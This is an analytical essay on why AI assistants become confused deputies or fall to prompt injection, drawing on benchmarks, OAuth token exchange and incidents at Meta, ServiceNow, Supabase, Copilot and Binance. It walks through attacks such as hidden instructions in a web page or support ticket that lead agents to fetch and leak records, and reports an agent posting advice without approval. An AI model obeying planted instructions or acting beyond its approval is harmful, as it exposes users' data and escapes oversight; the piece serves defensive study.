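Their example is an agent that, while summarizing customers' emails, reads one with an instruction to send all the customer data to an outside address. They include the second condition because people often want an assistant to follow a document. A recipe on a website may include an instruction to bake at 350°F. Nobody has authenticated the website, but a user who asked a cooking assistant for a recipe wants it to use that temperature. Ana might also upload a letter from her bank and ask the assistant to copy her new account number from it. A filter that blocked every instruction or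 account number from an outside document would block both of these uses.

Consider what happens if the company adds a check on Ana's rights before each call. When she asks for Ben's payslip, the check finds no permission for Ana on record 218 and refuses, however she phrased the request and whatever the model made of it. When the invoice changes her bank account, the check finds that Ana may change her own bank details, and allows it. The two questions, whether Ana has the right and whether Ana gave the instruction, are independent:

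| Where the instruction came from | Ana has the right | Ana lacks the right |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | ordinary request: allowed | confused deputy: refused |
| A document the model read | prompt injection: allowed | prompt injection: refused |

The bank account case closely resembles cross-site request forgery, where Ana's permissions also covered the forged request. Web developers defend against that attack by putting an unpredictable value in each form, but this would not work here if the model handles the value. The model reads the invoice and the application's text together and writes the call, so it could attach the value to the attacker's request as easily as to Ana's.

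The security firm Quarkslab built a small medical assistant that falls in the bottom right of the table. The logged-in patient was number 1, and a tool retrieved the medical history for whichever patient number the model supplied. At first, the patient could get another patient's history by asking for it. Quarkslab then added a sentence to the developers' instructions telling the model it could access only the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But when the patient uploaded a web page with a hidden comment requesting patient 2's records, the model called the tool with that number and displayed the result. Quarkslab then changed the tool to check the number against the patient's login, and the attack stopped working, even with the original instructions.

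Quarkslab's conclusion that the confused deputy is an authorization issue and not an AI issue is right for its example, because the patient had no right to the other record, wherever the instruction came from. It would be wrong for the invoice. If the hidden comment had asked for patient 1's own history and told the model to send it elsewhere, the repaired tool would have supplied the history.

### Who counts as the requester

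Many writers use one name for both failures. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy in which untrusted content gains the user's authority.

The term "confused deputy" accurately describes this attack. The user *u* in the general condition could be the invoice's author, who has no right to change Ana's bank details but can influence an assistant that has that right. Checking the author's rights would stop the attack, but the tool call contains no record that the invoice prompted it, so the application can check only the rights of Ana, the signed-in user. The shared name is misleading if someone infers from it that this check will stop both this attack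 and an ordinary confused deputy attack.

Applying the two definitions also requires very different information. The company can detect a confused deputy by looking up two permissions it already stores. To detect a prompt injection, it has to establish which of the texts the model read caused a particular call, and whether the call serves Ana's purpose. Siu and colleagues represent these judgements as "oracle functions", which specify the information a perfect defence would have. They acknowledge that real systems can only approximate these functions, and that tracing an action to the text that caused it is an unsolved problem in research on how models work internally.

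Even with perfect oracles, Siu and colleagues' definition of indirect prompt injection leaves a gap. Suppose a cooking assistant is ordering ingredients and the recipe page contains an instruction to pay with a particular card. They treat this as a violation because only the user should choose the card, but they also judge that the purchase serves the user's task, so by their own definition it is not an indirect prompt injection. Their overall formula for a secure action has the same gap. It accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the action serves the task, but it separately requires every action to serve the task, so whether the source is authenticated never affects the result. An attacker can exploit this by choosing an action that looks like part of the task, and experiments suggest that models are much more likely to follow such injections.

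David C mentions a simpler rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This is close to IPC Inspection, the defence that Felt and colleagues proposed for Android, and it has the same drawback. After reading the invoice, the assistant could do only what the hotel is allowed to do, so it could not file Ana's claim.

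### How a model differs from an ordinary program

Like the assistant, the portal was a deputy with broad permissions that could request the wrong record. A developer could find the reason by tracing the record number back through the code to the login or the browser's request. In an assistant, however, any argument may come from any text the model has read, including a document that arrived that morning. The dispatcher's check on the form of the arguments does not help much, because it would reject "Ben" where the tool expects a number but accept 218 in place of 217.

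Developers can sometimes take the choice away from the model. Quarkslab's shortest fix was a tool that takes no patient number and always fetches the signed-in user's history. A tool for Ana's own payslips could work the same way. But a payroll clerk's assistant needs to specify an employee, and a tool that pays suppliers needs an amount and a destination, so the model still has to supply some of the important values.

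The same request can also produce different calls. Siu and colleagues write an agent's next action as a sample from the model's output, given the user's request, the steps so far and the agent's memory:

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | request, earlier steps, memory)

A test in which the model declines to fetch Ben's record therefore shows only that it declined that time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public contest in which 464 people tried to manipulate 13 models. When successful attacks were rerun on the same models, many did not work a second time. For the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to attack, the success rate on a rerun was at least 50%. A company that tries each known attack only once before releasing an assistant could miss many that work half the time.

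The third difference, which makes prompt injection possible, is that a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks one passage as an instruction and another as data. David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, which developers can prevent with parameterized queries. These send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command, but language models have no equivalent. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to applications joining text from many sources into a single stream, which leaves the model without reliable information about where each part came from or how much authority it has.

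Developers can mark outside text as data or train models to prioritize the user's instructions. David C accepts that such techniques can reduce the risk, but is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He also warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection. He thinks it may never be possible to prevent it the way parameterized queries prevent SQL injection. He advises developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can, and to limit the damage with ordinary software.

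### What agent frameworks check by default

Most developers do not write their own dispatcher. They use a framework, a library that handles the exchange between the model and its tools, so the framework's defaults influence what many assistants check. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which gives models access to the payment company Stripe. The "capability gates" in the title control which tools a model can call at all, and are unrelated to the capabilities that Hardy recommended.

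Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, read fixed versions of the frameworks' public source code to see whether each framework checks a tool call after the model writes it and before it takes effect. The check had to determine whether the call's specific argument values were allowed, and refuse the call if it could not. It also had to be deterministic (always giving the same answer for the same call) and on by default.

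None of the three had such a check:

- LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by the name in the model's output, generally check the form of the arguments and run it. Developers can attach code that observes each call, but what that code returns does not block the call. They can also add a step in which a person approves calls, but it is not there by default.
- LlamaIndex looks up the name in the same way and passes the model's arguments to the tool. If no tool has that name, the framework tells the model so, and does not record a security event.
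- The Stripe toolkit lets developers list the permitted actions, and Stripe can restrict what a key may do. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the model's values for the amount, the currency, the customer and the address to which a payer returns.

To confirm the gap was real, Mellafe Zuvic wrote LangChain tools for a simulated merchant and gave the framework a fixed tool call that changed the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call, and the account changed. LlamaIndex did the same in a companion test. ScopeGate, a control the paper proposes, blocked the same call in LangChain.

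Mellafe Zuvic limits the claim to the frameworks' defaults and does not extend it to applications built on them. An assistant becomes a confused deputy only if its developers give it tools that change things and rely on the framework to check the calls. A developer who writes the check into the tool, as Quarkslab eventually did, is not affected. The audit did not test any live service or cover Stripe's own remote MCP server, and Mellafe Zuvic does not claim that any of the products has a formal vulnerability.

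The frameworks' developers could reasonably argue that a general-purpose library cannot determine which payout accounts belong to a merchant or which records Ana may read. Publishers of Kubernetes packages gave a similar reason for leaving out network policies. A framework could still require developers to supply a rule for each tool that changes something, and block the tool until they do. Currently, if a developer forgets the check, the assistant still works and the framework gives no warning.

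### Twenty-seven models

The missing check would matter less if models rarely made unauthorized calls, so Mellafe Zuvic also reports results from a companion benchmark of 27 models. Each model read text that asked for a dangerous action and presented it as a necessary step in the user's task. The benchmark measured how often each model attempted the action, in a sandbox that no money or secrets could leave.

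The 12 cheaper models, the kind a company might choose for a high volume of requests, attempted the action at a mean rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. Rates varied widely between individual models. Among the cheaper models, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air had a rate of 1.000, and gemini-3.1-flash-lite had 0.980. Among the flagships, glm-5.2 had 0.087 and gemini-3.1-pro-preview had 0.000, but some others had high rates.

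In separate runs, Mellafe Zuvic compared the disguised request with a crude one for the same action:

| Model | Crude request | Presented as part of the task |
|---|---|---|
| glm-4.7 | 0.283 | 1.000 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 0.000 | 0.571 |
| mistral-large | 0.027 | 0.459 |
| Latam-GPT, in English | 0.320 | 0.520 |
| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 0.240 | 0.040 |

The first three increases are large and unlikely to be due to chance. The results for Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, are harder to interpret because its increase in English was not statistically significant, its rate in Spanish fell, and Mellafe Zuvic ran a compressed version that could not make tool calls in the usual way. The result for gemma-3-12b-it should worry anyone who tests an assistant with obvious attacks, because the model would have passed such a test perfectly and then attempted more than half of the disguised requests.

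All of this is the work of one researcher. The comparison of crude and disguised requests used one author's collection of attacks, one delivery method and single-turn conversations. The paper gives no confidence interval for the difference between cheap and flagship models, and it groups them by a judgement about price and likely use, not by data on what companies run. A rate of 1.000 means that the model attempted the action every time in a sandbox, not that a theft succeeded.

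The 0.000 could also be due to chance. The paper leaves the number of trials per model in the sweep to the companion work. If it was 60, as is typical of the other runs, a model that makes the unauthorized call 5% of the time on average would still have about a 5% chance of never attempting it in the sweep.

### Whether better models will refuse

Because flagship models resist injection better than cheap ones, one could object that the problem may disappear as models improve, without anyone rebuilding their authorization. The best models may already decline nearly all injected requests. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who in July described Claude Opus 5 as "our least prompt injectable model yet" and very hard to attack successfully. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the attacks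 carried over from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

But the attacks from that contest no longer change. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a stronger automated attacker could still manipulate models that had looked robust, and that the models' resistance fell as the attacker improved. They tested the Gemini models without the protections that Google adds outside the model, so the results do not show how often an attack on a finished Google product would succeed. They do suggest that a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence that new ones will fail.

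More capable models are not reliably better at resisting attacks either. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 long computing tasks, with hostile instructions planted in places such as files, configuration settings and command output. Attack success ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% and correlated only weakly (−0.28) with the models' scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test. Dziemian and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation (−0.31), which was not statistically significant with 13 models. Larger models did tend to be more robust than smaller ones from the same company, and the contest's analysts attribute most of the variation to how each company trains its models. Companies have since replaced the models used in both studies, so the rates are probably out of date.

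INFUSE also found that no model openly refused in more than 1.0% of runs. When an attack failed, the model usually carried on without following the planted text. This is good for the user, but it means the company's staff cannot count refusals to find out how often somebody is attacking their assistant.

A model with a low average attack success rate can also be vulnerable in many scenarios. In the contest, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of the 13 models, 0.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts. Even so, participants succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios they tried against it. They could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they needed, so their task was easier than a real attacker's. But successes accumulated at a fairly steady pace for every model as participants kept trying.

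VentureBeat reports a clearer example from Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one attack succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts without safeguards. If the attempts on the graphical interface had been independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. The 78.6% figure is lower apparently because some set-ups held out however often the attacker tried, while others gave way with repetition. A company could therefore learn very little from a single average for the model about which kind of set-up it had built.

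Suppose an attacker sends every employee of the payroll company an invoice with a hidden instruction to change that employee's bank details, and the model follows it 0.5% of the time. With 400 employees, the attacker can expect to redirect two people's travel money. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has about an 87% chance of redirecting at least one person's. The invoices cost almost nothing to send, and the attacker can reword them and try again next month.

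A check that stops Ana from reading record 218 compares her permissions with the record number and gives the same result on every attempt, so it has no rate of this kind. The check can contain a mistake, such as the case-sensitive comparison in AWS AppSync, but once somebody finds it, a developer can correct it and the attack stops working for everyone.

A better model also cannot determine on its own whether Ana may see somebody else's pay. If she were Ben's manager, the same request might be proper. The answer depends on an entry in the company's access list, which a model cannot work out from skill at recognizing attacks. The application could include the relevant permissions in the model's prompt, but the model might not always apply them correctly. An application that has the permissions can make the comparison itself in one line of code. Surapani and colleagues state the general rule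 that software should treat a model's output as "an input to authorization, not as the authorization decision".

I think the objection has more force for prompt injection than for the confused deputy. If Ana lacks permission for a call, the company can refuse it whatever the model does, so the model's quality hardly matters. If she has permission but the instruction came from the invoice, checking her permissions doesn't help, and a model that ignores the hidden line 99.5% of the time is much better than one that follows it more than half the time. If the difference in the 27-model sweep holds more widely, companies that choose a cheap model for routine requests may lose much of that protection.

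## Failures in deployed AI assistants

Companies have deployed assistants like the payroll company's for the public and their own staff. Some fulfilled requests from people who had no right to what they asked for, and others followed instructions that an outsider had planted. One of the best-documented failures occurred at Meta, which had to describe it to state attorneys general.

### Meta's account recovery tool

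On 31 May 2026 Meta discovered that strangers were taking over Instagram accounts through one of its support tools. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the tool as an AI-assisted system for people locked out of their accounts. A user could ask it to email a password reset link. The system should have rejected requests to send the link to an address that did not belong to the account, but it sent the link anyway, and whoever received it could set a new password.

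The callers were strangers who had not proved who they were, and they relied on the assistant's permissions. SecurityWeek reports that the assistant had access to Meta's account management systems so that it could help people reset passwords and replace lost email addresses. The system did not check whether the address in the request matched the address on the account.

Press reports describe a step missing from Meta's letter. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the assistant would link a new email address to an account on request and send a one-time code to that address. The code shows that the requester can read the new mailbox, but it is no evidence that they own the account. The assistant also seems to have considered the requester's apparent location, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). Location is weak evidence of identity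 here for the same reasons as on an internal network.

SecurityWeek rightly calls the flaw a classic confused deputy. Nobody hid instructions in a document, so it was not prompt injection in the usual sense. Willison (2026) remarked that it hardly qualified as prompt injection.

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that Meta had only recently, in March, announced AI support for all Facebook and Instagram accounts, including the ability to reset passwords. Meta said at the time that it was "rigorously testing" each of these systems, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*.

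### How many accounts the attackers took

Meta's filing in *Data Breach Notices* (Office of the Maine Attorney General, 2026) dates the breach to 17 April and lists 20,225 people affected. Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, used internal Meta documents to report a larger figure of roughly 34,000. Some coverage then treated the larger figure as the size of the breach, including the headline of Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), although the article puts the number of compromised accounts at roughly 20,000.

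The two figures measure different things. In the documents that Isaac and Tan saw, 34,000 accounts were affected and attackers got into 20,000 of them. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta counts only users whose passwords were reset through the tool, who did not have two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code sent to a phone), and whose accounts an unauthorized person had probably entered. Meta calls its count an upper bound because some people who logged in after a reset may have been the real owners.

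Attackers probably reset the passwords on the remaining 14,000 or so accounts, but two-factor authentication then kept them out. The published reports do not confirm this explanation.

It would also explain why reports on two-factor authentication conflict. Quartz (2026) wrote that the flaw let attackers bypass it, and CPO Magazine reported that some victims said the same. Meta maintains that attackers could log in only to accounts without two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security reports that the attackers who released a video of the method also said it failed against accounts with a second factor. They had an incentive to exaggerate, so their admission is better evidence than Meta's denial. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to say that attackers had targeted such accounts with password resets but had not compromised them. An owner who received an unexpected reset could easily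 have concluded that the second factor had failed. A few victims' second factor may have failed for some other reason, but nothing published supports a general bypass.

Attackers changed the user names of more than 3,500 accounts, about one in six of those they entered. They claimed to have taken short names with a combined resale value of more than half a million dollars. Other attackers posted pro-Iranian propaganda on the Obama White House account, which had been dormant since 2017, and on the account of a senior US Space Force official.

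### Whether a person would have refused

Meta told the attorneys general that the tool "worked properly" and that the fault was a bug in "a separate code path". Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, likewise said that internal checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause. This account of the bug is plausible, because the model passed on the kind of request it was supposed to pass on, and the software behind it should have rejected the address. A better model would not have fixed that software. But the recovery tool did not work properly for account owners, wherever the bug was, because it sent reset links to strangers.

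Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* (2026) argues that much real-world authorization was never built into software because companies relied on the discretion of the employee handling the request. A support worker might have noticed that a stranger was trying to redirect a celebrity's recovery email and refused. When a company replaces that worker with an agent, nothing downstream refuses the request. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* makes the simpler claim that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity first.

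The argument describes a real risk, but Meta's breach is an awkward example of it. By Meta's account, which Stack Overflow accepts, software was supposed to compare the email addresses and did not, so the check that failed was broken code rather than an unwritten habit. Instagram may also have had few human support staff to replace. Krebs on Security quotes a description of its human support as "notoriously poor", with weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, and 404 Media reports that users who lost their accounts could not reach a human. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, pointed out that attackers already talk human support employees into handing over accounts.

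Human judgement would probably have made the most difference to the scale of the attack. The attackers took up to 20,225 accounts in the 44 days from 17 April to 31 May, an average of up to about 460 a day. Everyone who discovered the missing comparison could exploit it in the same way. Human support workers would have believed only some false stories, and attackers would have needed time to tell each one. Somebody on the team might also have questioned why so many people were losing their email addresses. However, a slower process would have lost some of the benefits of automation. Meta told Isaac and Tan that its automated support agents had raised the number of people recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada by 30% in a year.

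Stack Overflow's proposed repair adds a line of code that refuses to change the recovery email unless the signed-in user owns the account. That works for the expenses portal, where Ana has already logged in. Account recovery is unusually hard because people use it when they cannot log in, so the check would turn away the rightful owner along with the thief. The system has to rely on other evidence, such as control of an email address or phone number already on the account. If the owner has lost access to those as well, somebody has to weigh less certain evidence, and a careful employee would be most useful for that.

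Meta said it would not relaunch the tool until the system checked the email address against the account's existing information before starting any reset. On the day of the discovery, it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It then required affected account owners to verify their identity again and began reviewing similar recovery systems across its products. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, mentions reports that takeovers were still happening in early June, when Instagram had begun to alert users. Meta decided to pause one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, and leave all other products on, according to the internal documents.

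### ServiceNow's shared secret

ServiceNow sells software that large organizations use to run internal services such as IT support. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported that an outsider who knew any user's email address could operate ServiceNow's AI agents as that user. AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability* traces this flaw, CVE-2025-12420, to two weak identity checks.

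ServiceNow's chatbot accepts messages from outside platforms such as Slack. Each message contains a secret that identifies the platform, along with information that identifies the person. When ServiceNow added connections for AI agents, it shipped them with the same secret for every customer, so anyone who learned the secret could use it against all of them. These connections also accepted an email address as proof of who was writing, without a password or second factor. ServiceNow then handled the rest of the conversation with the permissions of the person who owned that address.

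The email address had the same weakness as the employee number that the portal sends in a header and the unsigned user name that accompanied Microsoft's Actor tokens. If the outsider gave an administrator's address, a check of that administrator's rights would have approved every request.

Costello considered the impersonation relatively harmless by itself, because an outsider could write to support staff under somebody else's name, perhaps to trick them, but could not see the replies. The agents made it much more serious. ServiceNow had supplied all its customers with a sample agent that could create records in any table of the database. Costello found an internal route that ran any active agent, although customers generally believed that an agent could run only where they had deployed it. In his demonstration, an outsider with no account used the sample agent to create a new user and make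 that user an administrator.

The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it asked in the same conversation, so the person impersonating the administrator could approve the request. Stack Overflow describes a related problem, which is that a model can satisfy some confirmations itself by producing the right words. An approval step adds protection only if the answer must come from someone whose identity the system has verified separately.

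ServiceNow fixed the flaw on 30 October, a week after AppOmni reported it. It replaced the secrets and removed the sample agent. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the company updated most of the systems it hosts, gave patches to customers who run their own, and had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The entry in GCVE, a public database of vulnerabilities, also lists exploitation as "none". Costello warned that customers could recreate the problem in their own connections and agents, and recommended requiring a second factor before the system links an outside user to an account.

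AppOmni called this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found by then. It sells a product for protecting ServiceNow's agents, so it has an interest in describing it that way. Most of the fault lay in ordinary identity code, which could have had the same mistakes without a language model behind it, but the agent determined how much an impersonator could do.

### A support ticket and a database key

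In a 2025 demonstration involving Supabase, which hosts databases for software developers, the assistant already had a credential for the whole database, so an attacker did not need to borrow a privileged identity, unlike in the ServiceNow case.

Supabase's customers commonly rely on row-level security, database rules that determine which rows each user may read or change. The payroll service lacks this kind of check. Supabase also issues a service key for trusted software, and the database skips the row-level rules for any request that includes the key.

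The security company General Analysis built a small customer support application to test what would happen when a developer connected an assistant to such a database through Supabase's MCP server. Customers could write tickets, and support staff could read them but not a separate table of secret access tokens. The developer used Cursor, an AI programming assistant, which accessed the database with the service key.

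The researchers, posing as a customer, submitted a ticket that contained instructions for the assistant. When the developer asked the assistant to show the latest open tickets, it read the instructions and followed them. It fetched the secret tokens and wrote them into the ticket, where the customer could see them.

The application's row-level rules were correct and would have stopped both the customer and the support staff from reading the tokens, but the database did not apply them to requests made with the assistant's key. Checking the developer's rights would not have helped either, since the developer was entitled to read every table. This was a prompt injection, and the credential made it much worse. Listing support tickets requires no access to secret tokens. If the assistant had held only the support staff's permissions, it could not have fetched the tokens even if it had followed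 every instruction in the ticket.

Supabase's engineers responded by encouraging developers to use a read-only mode and by adding text around query results instructing the model not to follow any instructions inside them. Read-only mode would have blocked the last step of the attack, writing the tokens into the ticket. The model could still have read the tokens, so an assistant with another way to send messages could have leaked them. The added text makes the model less likely to follow injected instructions but cannot rule it out. General Analysis demonstrated the attack in its own test application, using invented data.

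### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot avoids the fault in the Supabase set-up because it answers an employee's questions using only the emails, files and chats that employee may read. If the payroll company used it, Ana's Copilot could not open Ben's private files. In June 2025, Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw that let an attacker exploit the employee's own permissions.

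The attack began when an outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The employee did not have to open it. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material and follow the instructions by putting some of that material in a web address in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the address automatically, which sent the material to the outsider.

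Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read, but the system failed to control where that information could go once a stranger's text had entered the same conversation. The researchers got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and its restrictions on outside links. Aim Labs called the general problem a "scope violation", in which untrusted text from outside an organization causes a model to use privileged data from inside it.

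Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no affected customers. EchoLeak is therefore another demonstration rather than a known attack on customers. The attack worked even though Copilot already used the user's authority instead of a broad service account, so that restriction alone is not a sufficient remedy.

### Meta's "Sev 1" incident

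In March 2026, before the Instagram breach came to light, a different failure at Meta was labelled a "confused deputy". The Information reported it based on internal communications and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the incorrect advice, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data they were not authorized to view. Meta classified the incident as "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its scale.

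A Meta spokesperson said nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports no evidence that anyone exploited the access. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* quotes a statement that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The spokesperson also noted that a disclaimer identified the answer as coming from a bot, and said the employee could have avoided the problem by making other checks.

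By the published accounts, the agent only wrote a forum post, which gave nobody access to anything, and a person then made the change that exposed the data to the engineers. The agent's credentials allowed it to post, though it should have waited for approval first. VentureBeat grouped this incident with a case in which an agent deleted a Meta employee's emails, and described the pattern as a confused deputy, in which an agent with valid credentials passes every identity check while carrying out the wrong instruction. That description would fit this incident if the agent itself had opened the data to the engineers.

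The incident was not a confused deputy problem, because no requester obtained something it was not allowed to have. The employee had permission to make the change, and the agent influenced how they used it. If that made the employee a confused deputy, so would acting on any bad advice at work, and the term would no longer identify a fault in access control. It would be more useful to know why one employee's change could expose so much data without a second person reviewing it, but Meta has not published enough detail to explain this. VentureBeat observed that nobody had publicly explained the incident at a forensic level, and the reports do not describe what Meta changed afterwards.

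### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. It is the largest recent loss linked to an internal AI tool, and it is hard to classify. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the company rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials connected with the affected engineers. An outside expert interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* concluded that the exchange's own AI tools had become part of the attack.

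Yi He, Binance's co-chief executive, said that the theft might be connected to overly broad access the company granted while introducing internal AI tools. But InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reported at the end of November that investigators had not established the final technical cause. If the thieves got an AI tool to use permissions they lacked, the theft was a confused deputy attack. If they stole an engineer's credentials and operated the tool as that engineer, the theft more closely resembles the later stages of the Capital One breach. In either case, excessive permissions would have increased the damage.

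### Mechanisms and frequency

Leaving Binance aside until its cause is known, the other cases differ in whether a check of the requester's rights would have helped:

| Case | Permissions used | Exploited or demonstrated | Would checking the requester's rights have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's recovery tool | The assistant's | Exploited | Yes, with proof that the requester owned the account |
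| ServiceNow | The impersonated user's | Demonstrated | Only after verifying who the requester was |
| Supabase | The service key's | Demonstrated | No, because the developer could read everything |
| EchoLeak | The user's own | Demonstrated | No, because the user could read the data |
| Meta's Sev 1 | The employee's own, as far as reported | No known attacker | Probably not |

One well-documented case is enough to establish that a mechanism works. EchoLeak shows that a model can leak data through permissions that an administrator assigned correctly, and the ServiceNow demonstration shows that an attacker can answer an agent's request for confirmation.

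The cases provide almost no information about how often assistants fail, because each became public for a reason unrelated to how common its fault is. Meta's recovery breach exposed personal data, so the company had to notify officials. Researchers chose to examine ServiceNow, Supabase and Copilot, popular products whose flaws attract attention. Reporters obtained internal documents about the Sev 1 incident, and Binance could hardly have concealed the loss of $6.3 billion. An assistant could show one employee another's payslip without anyone outside the company ever learning of it, or anyone inside if the logs record only the assistant's name.

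Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many assistants are in use and what they can do. Stack Overflow cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that 40% of enterprise applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5% at the start of the year. Even if that proves accurate, the figure would not distinguish an agent that summarizes meeting notes from one that resets passwords.

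Public collections of AI incidents depend largely on press coverage and inherit its labels. In the OECD's incident monitor, the AI-generated summary of *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) attributes the exposure to an agent that "acted without approval" and omits the employee who followed its advice. A researcher who counted confused deputies from such summaries could easily include this incident by mistake. The researcher would also have to choose between counting flaws and counting people affected, since Meta's recovery breach involved one missing comparison but affected as many as 20,225 people.

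## Passing the user's authority along a chain of calls

When Ana asks the assistant what she earned in October, the application could attach proof that the request is for her, and the payroll service could then check her permissions as well as the assistant's. The proof has to come from a system the payroll service already trusts to identify employees, normally the one that signed Ana in, so an employee number in a header would not be enough. In OAuth, the family of web standards that covers bearer tokens, the system that issues this proof is called the authorization server.

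### Impersonation and delegation

The 2020 standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, sets out the usual method. A program sends the authorization server a token it already has and gets back a different one for its next call.

The new token can use impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, it names only Ana, so the payroll service cannot tell the assistant's request from one she made herself. With delegation, it names both Ana and the assistant and shows that the assistant is acting for her.

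Either approach would stop Ana from reading Ben's record, because the payroll service would check her permissions. Impersonation is easier to introduce, since a service that already accepts employees' own tokens needs no changes. But the company may want to let Ana change her tax code without letting a language model do it for her, and the payroll service cannot apply that rule if the assistant's requests look the same as hers. Its log would also record the assistant's mistakes as Ana's.

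### Exchanging a token

With delegation, the exchange works like this:

1. Ana signs in, and the application receives a token that names her.
2. Before calling the payroll service, the application sends this token to the authorization server as the subject token, which identifies the person it is acting for. It adds an actor token, which identifies the assistant. It also states the audience, meaning the service it wants to call, and the scope, meaning the kind of access it needs.
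3. The authorization server validates both tokens and decides whether the assistant may act for Ana. Her token can include a field, `may_act`, that names a program allowed to do so.
4. The authorization server signs a new token, and the application attaches it to the call.

The contents of the new token might be:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "employee-1042",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant" },
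  "aud": "payroll",
  "scope": "payslip.read",
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796472060
}
```

The `sub` field (for "subject") names Ana, and `act` names the assistant as the actor. The last two fields give the times of issue and expiry in seconds since 1970, so this token lasts one minute. The authorization server signs the whole token, so the assistant cannot replace 1042 with Ben's number. Microsoft's Actor tokens lacked this protection because nobody signed the part that named the user.

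If the assistant hands the work to a second agent, that agent can exchange the token again. The new token would contain `"act": { "sub": "pay-analyst", "act": { "sub": "assistant" } }`, with the earlier actor nested inside the current one. The standard requires the payroll service to base its decision on the current actor and the top-level fields, and to treat earlier actors as information only. The authorization server must therefore include any limit that applies to the assistant but not to the second agent in the new token's scope when it issues the token.

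The standard leaves that to each organization. It suggests using scope to limit abuse but does not require each new token to be narrower than the last. A program can also request too much access by accident. If it requests a single token with read and write access for both the payroll and expenses services, the request covers all four combinations, even if the program only needs to read from one and write to the other. Cancelling Ana's original token does not necessarily cancel the tokens obtained with it, which is a good reason to give those tokens short lifetimes.

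### The intersection rule

With this token, the payroll service can combine three limits. Let *U* be the set of actions the user may take, *P* the set the program may take and *T* the set the task needs. For a request on a user's behalf,

effective permission = *U* ∩ *P* ∩ *T*

so the payroll service allows an action only if all three sets contain it. The `sub`, `act` and `scope` fields tell it which three sets to use. Suppose the company lets the assistant read pay records and change bank details for any employee, but not change tax codes:

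| | Read pay records | Change bank details | Change tax codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (*U*) | her own | her own | her own |
| Assistant (*P*) | all 400 | all 400 | none |
| Scope `payslip.read` (*T*) | all 400 | none | none |
| Effective permission | Ana's own | none | none |

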